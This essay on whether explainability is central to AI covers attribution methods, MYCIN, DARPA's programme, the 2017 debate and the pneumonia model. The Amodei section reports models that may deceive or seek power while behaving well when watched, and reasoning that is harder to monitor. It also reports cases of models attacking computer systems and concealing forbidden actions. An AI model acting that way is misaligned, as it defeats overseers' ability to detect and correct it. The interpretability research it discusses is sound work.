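# Is explainability a central goal of AI, or secondary to intelligent behaviour?

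## What explainability means and how it became disputed

Explainability is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of tools applied to it, to give people understandable reasons for its outputs. It matters most for deep networks, which are made of many layers of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Deep networks can be very accurate, but people cannot read the reasons for a particular output directly from the network. Some researchers hold that a system that cannot explain itself falls short of intelligence, or at least that nobody should rely on it. Others hold that the field's goal is intelligent behaviour, and that explanations can be added where someone needs them.

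A bank might use a deep network to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. For one applicant, the estimate is 40%. The loan officer, the system's user, has to decide whether to follow or override it, and wants to know whether anything about this case makes the figure doubtful. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant, the affected person, wants to know what counted against the application, whether the refusal was fair, and what to change before applying again. The model's developer wants to know whether the network has learned a pattern that will hold for next year's applicants or an accident of the training data.

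Different people need different explanations of the same credit model. According to *SHAP in Practice*, a guide to explaining such models, a lender can satisfy American rules by writing "delinquent past credit obligations" in a refusal letter, but not "engineered feature 37 exceeded threshold". But an engineer would much rather have the feature number. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021) at the credit bureau Equifax list three uses for explanations of credit models in the United States: telling applicants why they were refused, alerting them to problematic data on their files, and checking that lending is fair.

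### The terms

Interpretability is how well people, usually researchers, can understand how a model works inside. The engineer who asks which computations produced the 40% wants interpretability, while the applicant wants an explanation and would have no use for a diagram of the network. A bank might give applicants useful reasons from a network whose workings nobody understands, or it might understand its model perfectly and tell applicants nothing.

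The literature does not consistently distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) uses them interchangeably, and Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list seventeen terms in use, among them intelligibility, transparency and sensemaking. Some of the confusion arises because different groups use different terms. According to Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, theorists of deep networks tend to say "interpretability", while people concerned with ethics and policy also use "intelligibility" and "legibility", and each group has its own motive for seeking explanations.

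A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but cannot explain. Sokol and Flach, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, write that the system may be too complex for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. A bank's simple scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the bank will not publish it, and no advance in AI research would change that.

The bank could also choose an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts about the applicant, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton also warns against assuming that a whole family of models is readable. He distinguishes three things that "readable" could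 mean:

- A person can step through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. A rule list with thousands of entries fails this, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing.
- Each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. Even here the meaning can be fragile: in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity.
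- People understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it always settles on one solution. Linear models have this property and deep networks lack it.

If the bank keeps its deep network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself. Such an explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, but it can sound convincing without being faithful. In Lipton's example of a game-playing system, one model chose the moves and researchers trained another to put the strategy into words, using explanations that human players had given. This training rewards the second model for sounding like a human player, so its account can be plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chose. A bank that trained a text generator on old refusal letters would run the same risk.

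### Why a deep network has no rules to read

Norvig (2017), in *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, described a change in how people build software. A programmer thinks through the possible situations and writes rules for them, whereas a trainer shows the computer examples until it can do the task. In a deep network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, or weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers in the examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse if debt exceeds half of income". The network may well contain something similar, but spread over a great many weights, each of which also affects other decisions. It is easy to print out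 all the weights, but Preece (2018) argues in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that, while a list of the rules an older system applied may or may not help a reader, a set of network weights "is unlikely to be informative to anyone".

Many post-hoc methods therefore leave the inside alone and work from inputs and outputs. The commonest family is feature attribution, which gives each fact about the case a share of the responsibility for the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refused applicant has three late payments and debts equal to 60% of income, while a typical approved applicant has no late payments and debts of 30%. The engineer runs the network on all four combinations:

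| Late payments | Debt as share of income | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 0 | 60% | 14% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |

The obvious approach, undoing one fact at a time, counts part of the effect twice. Without the late payments, the estimate falls by 26 points, from 40% to 14%. Without the extra debt, it falls by 22 points, to 18%. Those drops add up to 48 points, but this applicant's estimate is only 30 points above the typical applicant's. Together, the late payments and extra debt raise the estimate by much more than the sum of their separate effects, and both calculations include that joint effect in full.

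SHAP, a widely used attribution method, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which the facts could be added. Adding the late payments first raises the risk by 8 points (from 10% to 18%), and adding them second raises it by 26 (from 14% to 40%), which averages to 17. For the debt, the figures are 4 and 22, which average to 13. The two shares now add up to the full 30-point increase, and the bank's letter can list late payments first and debt second.

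This helps an applicant who would otherwise get a refusal with no explanation, but the numbers are easy to misread. Someone might expect a 13-point improvement from paying off the extra debt, but even for this network the table gives 22. The result also depends on which applicant counts as typical. If late payments and heavy debt nearly always occur together, two of the table's four rows may describe almost no real people. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and notes that SHAP's shares add up by design but the method is based on the assumption that the facts are independent of one another. When they aren't, the shares can differ from what would happen if someone changed the facts.

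LIME, another popular method, also varies the input. It makes many altered copies of a case, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple, readable model to the results. For images, as Preece describes, it alters whole patches of the picture and returns a set of patches that pushed the network towards its answer.

### From MYCIN to deep learning

Explanations were once much easier to provide. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning that it held its medical knowledge as explicit if-then rules taken from specialists. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*.

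*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the explanations worked. The rules used only 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. During a consultation it also kept a "history tree", recording each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree towards the larger goal, or HOW to move down towards the evidence.

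In one printed session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and displays the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY displays the next goal, identifying the organism. When the doctor asks HOW it was established that the organism is gram-negative, the program cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

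Such explanations were faithful almost automatically, since the doctor was reading the rule that the program had run. But *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, concedes that the program contained no knowledge of why a rule was true, which made it poorly suited to teaching anyone who did not already know the medicine. Preece adds that the parts of the program written as ordinary code rather than rules, such as the part that drew up lists of drugs, played no role in the explanations. He also notes that the traces did little to help developers when bugs came from unexpected interactions among rules.

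Preece concludes from the expert-system era that explanation should be designed into an AI system from the start and is "not a bolt-on". But MYCIN's team recalls that explanation was not a primary focus of the original conception. The explanation facility grew out of a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's creators, that displayed the current rule in programming code. At the weekly meetings, the group saw that an English version would help physicians. Explanation became a major focus only afterwards, and in a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable advisory program.

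According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, expert systems lost ground because they were expensive to build and broke down too easily in the complexity of the real world. Explanation had little to do with their decline. The document is the call for proposals that opened the Pentagon research agency's programme on 10 August 2016. Machine learning succeeded where hand-written rules had failed, but the models that worked best were the hardest for people to follow. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and decision trees the most explainable. Sokol and Flach call this trade-off "much disputed".

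DARPA wanted to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to judge why an algorithm has flagged some activity for investigation. It wanted them to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, so an explanation that made analysts trust a bad recommendation would have failed. DARPA invited three kinds of work: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, developing models that are inherently interpretable, and treating any model as a black box and inferring a simpler approximation from its behaviour. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, date the program's conception to 2015 and the research to the four years from 2017.

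### The dispute of 2017

Peter Norvig, Google's research director, had already challenged this premise. On 22 June 2017 he told an audience in Sydney that people often make up explanations for their decisions afterwards, and that checking a system's outputs over many cases is a better way to find bias. He too used the example of a refused loan. Computerworld reported his remarks in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017), the statistician Roger Peng responded that he was "genuinely amazed", although he found the point about human psychology reasonable.

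Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* set Norvig against David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's project to build Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Ferrucci wanted an explanation so that he could criticise it. According to Axios, Norvig had argued that future machines should not be expected to explain themselves. Computerworld quoted him more mildly, as saying it was "good to have the explanation" and as also wanting checks on the outputs. Norvig and Ferrucci probably disagreed less than the Axios article suggests.

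The dispute reached the field's main research conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS), in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. The organisers of a symposium there, described in NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, scheduled a moderated debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three of the speakers. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that it does not and emphasised testing. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to another talk at the conference, he wrote that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Caruana, of Microsoft Research, had warned ten months earlier, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), that accurate models can be dangerous in medicine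 when nobody understands them.

### One word, several aims

Lipton had already suggested why such debates are hard to settle. He argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data doesn't measure something they care about, and that what is missing differs from case to case. He found five purposes for interpretability in the literature, and the bank could have any of them.

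Trust is the vaguest. If it means only confidence that the model is accurate, good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. But a loan officer may also want to know which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs on applications that any experienced officer would judge correctly, that is a reason to keep the officer in charge, whatever the model's average accuracy.

An economist may instead want to know whether the facts that the network associates with default also cause it. Models of this sort learn only associations, so examining one can suggest a causal hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

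Explainability can also help when a model is used in new settings. Test cases usually come from the same pool as the training cases, but the cases a model handles in use may differ from both, which researchers call distribution shift. In Lipton's credit example, the applicants themselves cause the shift. A borrower can improve the ratio of debt to available credit by asking for higher limits, without becoming any more able to repay. An engineer who can see how heavily the model relies on that ratio has some warning of this problem.

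A model may also inform a person who makes the decision. An explanation can then help that person without revealing how the model works. For example, seeing five similar past applications and their outcomes might help a loan officer more than any account of the network.

Fairness is the last purpose on the list. Ordinary measures of accuracy give little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. Lipton adds that for applicants to contest a decision, the explanation must contain claims that could be shown false and include a way to change the decision if those claims prove false.

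The feature attribution in the bank's letter tells the applicant something useful, but it does not show that late payments cause default, that the model will remain accurate in a recession, or how the bank treats applicants as a group. Lipton advised anyone who claims interpretability to fix a definition and then show that the method meets it. At the 2017 symposium, he was still complaining, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, that technical solutions had arrived before the questions they were supposed to answer.

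"Central" is also ambiguous, because people who call explainability a central goal of AI may mean any of three things. One is that explaining is part of intelligence. On this view, a network that returns 40% and cannot explain the figure has done only part of a good loan officer's job, however accurate the figure. That is largely a claim about what the word "intelligence" should cover, so measuring accuracy will not settle it.

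Another claim is that reliable systems require explainability, because developers who cannot see a model's reasons will overlook errors that their tests miss. Evidence could refute this claim by showing that testing and monitoring catch the same errors without any explanation.

The remaining claim is that explanation is a duty to people. The bank would then owe the applicant reasons even if its network were right about every loan, and some laws already go some way toward requiring this. A person can accept this duty and reject both of the other claims. A person might also think a Go program less intelligent because it can't explain its moves, even though nobody is owed an explanation of them.

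People who call explainability secondary see it as a way to achieve other goals, such as finding errors, persuading doctors to use a system or letting applicants challenge a refusal. They think developers should provide it when one of those goals requires it, so they could still insist that every refused applicant receive an explanation.

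## The case for explainability as a central goal

The claim that explaining is part of intelligence and the claim that reliable systems require it rest on separate arguments.

### Predicting and conveying

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *David Ferrucci*, the former head of the Watson project describes two kinds of intelligence. The first is the ability to predict. Someone gives a system past data and tells it which result matters, and the system finds a pattern that lets it predict new cases. Ferrucci counts the system as smart if it is right more often than not, and smarter still if it needed little data or worked out for itself what was worth predicting. He doesn't object to deep learning here, since this is what it does.

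The second kind includes conveying how one did it. If someone predicted markets better than anyone else but could not describe or teach the method, Ferrucci would call that person a "savant", or an "alien intelligence" relative to other people. He thinks humans see animals in much the same way, as creatures that do things we can't quite comprehend and that they can't explain in our terms. He considers the most intelligent people in the world to be the scientists and philosophers who work through the details and publish their arguments, rather than the savant who closes his eyes and produces a number.

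Ferrucci agrees that a savant's answers can be very useful, but he worries about the person who has to act on them. In his example, a manager asks whether to launch a product today or tomorrow, and an employee recommends a date because of "a good feeling about it". The employee may have been right before, but the manager is about to risk the company on the decision. Ferrucci holds that an adviser, human or machine, is "obliged to make me understand" how it reached the answer, so that the manager or a wider community can judge whether the reasoning makes sense. Otherwise, he doubts that people can take responsibility for the decision. Axios reported in 2017 that Ferrucci did not want to gamble on a computer's answer without knowing its rationale.

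This is too strong as a general claim about responsibility. Hospitals take responsibility for giving drugs that pharmacologists don't fully understand, because trials have shown what the drugs do. A responsible person needs good grounds for relying on an answer, and a long record of correct answers can provide them. But Ferrucci's case has hardly any record to go on, since a company launches a given product only once. The bank, by contrast, makes thousands of loans and finds out how each one ends. Its loan officer could reasonably rely on the network's record for an ordinary applicant, and would want reasons mainly for an unusual one.

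Ferrucci also sets a rather loose standard for explanations. When the interviewer suggests that an explanation may have nothing to do with the truth, Ferrucci accepts that it could be wrong and says that it ultimately has to convince. He says even a mathematical proof has to convince other mathematicians. He sees the danger in this and warns that everyone will do badly if the listeners reason badly. But an unfaithful explanation could still meet his standard, and hearing it would not make the manager any safer.

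Ferrucci thought machines lacked a background of shared ideas. His daughter once had a first-grade reading assignment that said electricity was produced by water flowing over turbines. When asked how electricity is created, she could answer correctly by matching the words, but she told him she had no idea what the answer meant. Ferrucci calls the missing background a "framework". People share many frameworks, such as the idea that groups have goals and compete for scarce resources, and explanations work by appealing to them. His company, Elemental Cognition, was trying to connect the patterns that neural networks find to such frameworks.

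He presents this as his own goal. He calls it "a reality" that someone could build a machine that does a job better than people but cannot explain it to them. His argument therefore describes the kind of AI he wants, and is compatible with other people wanting another kind.

### Intelligence as the creation of explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) ran in abridged form. He calls the ability to create new explanations the unique ability of "people". By people he means humans and any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He takes the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot extract theories from observations, but have to guess at explanations, then criticise and test them.

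Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that even learning to make a fire by imitation requires guessing what each action is for. The learner watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it, a performance too long and unfamiliar to copy without such guesses. Apes copy useful behaviours without understanding their purpose, so they can copy only fairly simple ones. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses is not enough either, because somebody first has to come up with the right guess.

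Deutsch's example of competence without thinking is the chess engine. According to him, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. The chess engine plays well because its designers have excluded such ideas.

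Deutsch is talking about explaining the world, which doesn't require a machine to explain itself to a user. A machine that discovered a new law of physics would meet his standard even if it didn't disclose its methods. He expects that an AGI could refuse to display its abilities, and that nobody could prove in advance which thoughts it would never have. A bank engineer who wants to vouch for next year's decisions would be better off with something like the chess engine than with an AGI.

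In September 2025, Deutsch came closer to asking for self-explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that works out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum physics with gravity, and can explain its thinking. Deutsch replied that he thought this would count as AGI, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the model would have to explain why it picked that problem as well as how it solved it. A human physicist can do both without knowing anything about neurons. The story Deutsch wants would give the thinker's reasons, but an engineer looking for a faulty computation would need a different kind of explanation.

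### Learning from a single explained case

If explaining is part of intelligence, it should make a system better at something. Explanation-based learning, which Tom Mitchell and colleagues set out in 1986, is a clear case, because the program generalises from a single example by proving why it is an example of the concept being learned.

Suppose the program has to learn when one object can safely stand on another. (This adapts one of their examples, with different figures.) It starts with a definition that stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter. Its background knowledge includes the facts that weight is volume times density and that an end table weighs 5 kilograms. Then it receives one case, a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 20 litres and a density of 0.1 kilograms per litre.

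1. The program proves that the case fits the definition. The box weighs 20 × 0.1 = 2 kilograms and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter.
2. It checks which facts the proof used. The box's volume and density are there, and so is the fact that the lower object is an end table. The colours are not, so the program discards them.
3. It replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the proof would still work. The result is a general rule: any object whose volume times density is less than 5 kilograms can safely stand on any end table.

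This program needs only one box to learn that colour is irrelevant, whereas a program that could only compare examples might need many boxes in many colours. An engineer can also read the proof to see where the rule came from.

But somebody had to supply the background knowledge. The program creates no explanations in Deutsch's sense. It combines rules it already has, so its conclusions reflect any gaps in those rules. None of them mentions shape, for example, so the program would also approve a 2-kilogram ball. For many tasks, such as recognising a face in a photograph, nobody has managed to write adequate rules.

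The proof also helps the system learn even if no user ever sees it. So the example supports the claim that explanations can help a machine think, but gives much less support to the claim that a machine must explain itself to people.

### Competence without explanation, and the reverse

People often have skills they can't explain. A gifted chess player may see the right move at once but struggle to say why it is right. Ferrucci himself points out that people relied on dropped objects to fall well before they understood gravity. Whether such skill counts as full intelligence again depends on how intelligence is defined.

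Language models complicate the argument because they can explain a subject well without explaining how they produced their own words. They explain electricity, contract law or the rules of football fluently, at whatever level the reader asks for. One could have explained turbines to Ferrucci's daughter.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the company's researchers traced the steps a model takes when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. By following activity inside the network, they found that the representation of Dallas triggers that of Texas, which combines with "capital" to trigger Austin. If asked to explain its answer, the model could have responded that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This explanation would have been true and would have matched the computation, but a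 model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin could have given the same one.

Language models therefore already largely do what the argument from intelligence requires, but the loan officer still doesn't know why the network produced its 40%. Anyone who thinks that systems must account for their own outputs needs another reason.

### When the stated goal leaves something out

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that people need explanations when the problem they have set the machine is incomplete, meaning that it omits something they care about.

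The bank's network has a precise goal, to predict default. The bank also wants to treat applicants fairly, obey the law and avoid nasty surprises in a recession. If it can express one of these aims as a number, it can add it to the training goal or test for it directly. It can do neither for aims that nobody can state precisely or has thought to state. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this problem from ordinary uncertainty, such as when the true risk behind the 40% might be 35% or 45%. A statistician can estimate that margin of error, but not the effect of a requirement that is missing from the problem.

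Their argument exempts many systems. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a problem thoroughly and tested the solution in real use. Responding to their paper in *When do we need interpretability?*, Peng (2017) accepts that a Netflix customer cares only whether the recommended film is good. But he expects such exemptions to shrink, because a lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not". When something goes wrong, "we need to know exactly where the levers are" to repair the machine.

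An explanation can reveal a requirement that nobody had stated, because people recognise many mistakes that they would never have thought to list in advance. The best-known example comes from a medical project that Rich Caruana worked on.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, Caruana and his colleagues trained many kinds of model on the same data to predict which patients diagnosed with pneumonia would die. A good model would help decide whom to admit, since high-risk patients needed a hospital bed and doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-based model was less accurate, but anyone could read it, and Caruana recalls that one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

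The team took this to the doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia but decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they probably seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and probably admit most of them at once, some to intensive care. The treatment is so effective that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital sent them home because of their low risk, they would lose the care that keeps it low.

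A hypothetical example shows why accuracy on test patients did not reveal the danger. Suppose that every asthmatic patient in the data received prompt hospital treatment and 5% of them died, but that 20% would have died at home. A network that predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients is correct, and scores better than one that predicts 20%. Doubling the number of test patients would not have changed the result, because the data contained no asthmatic patients who had stayed at home.

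Doshi-Velez and Kim had this kind of gap in mind. The models had learned to predict who would die given the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who could safely do without it, so using the predictions to decide that would have been dangerous. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use the same asthma pattern to set its prices, because its customers would still receive the usual care.

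The team decided not to use the neural network. They had not seen the asthma pattern inside it, but they were fairly sure it had learned the pattern from the same data, and they could not see what else it had learned. Years later, researchers at Microsoft and Cornell improved the generalised additive model, a statistical method from the 1980s. Such a model calculates how much each fact about a patient contributes to the risk and adds the contributions up, so people can inspect and correct each one. On the old pneumonia data, the new model was as accurate as the best neural network. It also revealed more patterns like the asthma one, which justified the team's caution. Patients with chest pain or heart disease had a lower risk of dying, presumably because they too got faster and more aggressive care.

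Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. Other facts in a patient's record, such as medication, might stand in for it, and the pattern would then be harder to see. He recommends keeping asthma in the data and correcting what the model does with it.

The case is strong evidence that a good test score can hide a deadly mistake. It is weaker evidence for the value of explaining black boxes, because nobody explained the neural network. The pattern showed up in a second, readable model, and doctors knew enough to find it suspicious. Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models from the start when the stakes are high.

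Even the readable rules exposed only one of the three patterns. If the team had corrected only the asthma pattern and then used the network, it might have sent home patients with heart disease. Someone could also have found the asthma pattern by testing the network on pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in whether they had asthma. But that person would first have had to suspect asthma, and the team suspected it because of the readable rule.

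### Amodei's race

Amodei makes a similar argument about much larger systems. The pneumonia model performed one task, but a large language model can perform so many that its developers cannot list everything it might do wrong.

Amodei's central worry is deception. Training might unintentionally produce a model that tends to deceive people or seek power. Developers usually look for faults by watching how a model behaves, but a deceptive model might behave well because they are watching. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer might be informative, but it would be foolish to rely on it. This is a better reason for looking inside a model than the pneumonia case, where nothing was concealing the asthma pattern and the right test would have caught it.

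He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with further training and scan it again. The tools would come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. The main obstacle is that most individual units respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore looked for combinations of units, called features, that each represent a single concept. In one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found more than 30 million features, including one for hedging or hesitating. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected what the model wrote.

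Amodei admits that this is a small part of the whole. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be 3% at best. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". In 2025 Amodei was also willing to bet strongly that a true MRI for AI would exist within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models.

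As of early December 2026, Anthropic has between four weeks and thirteen months to reach its goal, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

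Anthropic might still reach the 2027 goal, since a monitor can catch a problem without anyone understanding the whole network. Lindsey attributes the change largely to the urgency of present-day problems. Developers often monitor a language model by reading its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out an answer. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning trace is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

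There is also more misbehaviour to investigate. In 2025, Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI models have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. All this strengthens Amodei's case for looking inside models. It also suggests that interpretability is not winning the race he describes, because models do more of their reasoning out of sight and two leading teams have put off trying to understand them fully.

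### Explanations for developers

The argument from hidden faults mainly supports giving explanations to people who can find and repair those faults. In the pneumonia project, these were the researchers and the doctors who advised them. A doctor on the ward who read "low risk, partly because of asthma" might also have caught the mistake, so explanations for users can sometimes serve the same purpose. But doctors would have had to catch it again with each patient, whereas a correction before release would have protected every patient.

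Amodei's scan would likewise be for developers, who are the doctors in his comparison. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says that Anthropic's interpretability work had no commercial application for three or four years and still had none, apart from some early trials. In the 2025 essay, he hopes to change this by selling to industries that highly value explanations. He mentions mortgage decisions, which lenders must legally explain whether or not their models have faults.

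People who work with explanation methods report a similar divide. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Debugging a model was a goal for 18 of them, and complying with regulations was a goal for only 3. The methods had helped significantly or moderately, according to 26 respondents, but 15 had found it difficult to explain the results to end users. The explanations were also not always sound enough for debugging, and 15 respondents did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. The sample is small and contains only people who had chosen to use such methods, so it probably overstates how useful they are in general.

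## The case for intelligent behaviour first

Peter Norvig, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, all judge an AI system mainly by its results, but their positions differ. Norvig wants banks to give explanations, but also to do more. Hinton objected to rules that would require explanations, and LeCun was mainly defending researchers who build things before anyone has a theory of them. An objection to one of these positions may not apply to the others.

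### What a single explanation cannot show

Norvig prefers to talk about trust, validation and verification, and in AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig* he calls explanations one tool for achieving them. If a bank refused him a loan, he would want to know why, but he couldn't tell whether the answer was true. In the version Computerworld reported, the bank says he didn't have enough collateral. It could give the same explanation if the real reason was his skin colour, whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

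A pattern over many decisions can show that a stated reason is incomplete. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from white people and 1,000 from Black people, all with similar collateral, income and debts. It refuses 200 of the white applicants and 350 of the Black applicants, and every refusal letter cites collateral. No single letter looks suspicious, but the 2,000 decisions together show that collateral does not fully explain the refusals.

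This check requires someone to decide which applicants count as similar, and it requires the bank to know their race, which it may not record. It also gives no information about individuals. If the bank had refused both groups at the same rate, 150 of the 350 would have got their loans, but nobody can tell from the totals which 150. The bank can use the result to correct its network, but a refused applicant still needs information about her own case.

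Norvig suggests a conversation with the applicant. She should be able to challenge the explanation, ask what would have happened if some fact had been different, and find out what she would need to change. A bank that uses a neural network can answer such questions by rerunning her application with that fact changed. Such a conversation is harder to provide than a letter listing factors.

Hinton makes a similar point about bias in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He expects a network trained on old white men's decisions about mortgages for young Black women to pick up some of the men's bias. But engineers can freeze the network's weights and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they notice they are being examined, which he calls the "Volkswagen effect". He doubts that anyone can remove bias completely,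 so he aims for systems considerably less biased than the ones they replace.

Hinton's method of judging a system by testing its behaviour can fail if the system recognises the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests by detecting the test conditions and making the engine run more cleanly, even though the software was as fixed as a trained network. The method suits the credit model, because nothing in a row of figures about an applicant marks it as a test. A language model's input often does contain such clues, which is why Amodei wants to look inside the model.

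### Skills that nobody can explain

Norvig doubts people's explanations of their own decisions. Hinton went further in a 2018 interview with *WIRED*, arguing that regulators should not require explanations from AI systems, since people can't explain most of what they do either. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates recalls in an article about Hinton's views, *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), that Forbes soon published replies from eight experts.

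Hinton has also used the example of a scrawled 2, which almost anyone can recognise without being able to say how. A 2021 blog post gives a blunt reply in its title, *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model*.

The reply is fair, because a 2 is unusually easy to check. Two people who look at it will nearly always agree, but nobody can check a 40% risk of default by looking at it. Institutions often do demand reasons from people whose decisions deprive others of money or liberty. A judge may not know how an idea first came to her, but she still has to write an opinion that other lawyers can compare with the evidence and the law.

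People's long experience of how other people's perception fails is also a poor guide to how networks fail. Norvig recalls that researchers thought they were close to human performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until they discovered adversarial images. These contain small changes that hardly affect people but make a network give the wrong answer. Norvig blames "our low dimensional metaphors". People imagine a flat map with a region for cats, a region for dogs and a small disputed area between them. He thinks a better picture would have a million dimensions, with "cat" as a winding path through them, and nobody knows what the network will do one step off the path.

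A network and a person can have the same score but very different weaknesses. Norvig recommends more testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

### The surgeon with the 90% cure rate

On 20 February 2020, Hinton asked his Twitter followers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

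Banning the AI surgeon would mean ten fewer cures for every 100 patients. Supporters of a ban would have to say what patients get in return, and it is hard to think of an explanation that would make up for that loss. It would also be hard to find a better example against banning every unexplained system, but the example concerns only the law. A patient could want the AI surgeon to be legal and also want researchers to find out how it works, if only to save some of the ten patients in every 100 it fails to cure.

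The example also assumes that the cure rates are known and will hold for the person choosing. Baeza-Yates objects that no rational person would decide on an average without knowing where it came from. The AI surgeon might do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. These invented figures match Hinton's averages:

| | Share of patients | Cured by the AI surgeon | Cured by the human surgeon |
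|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cases | 80% | 97% | 82% |
| Unusual cases | 20% | 62% | 72% |
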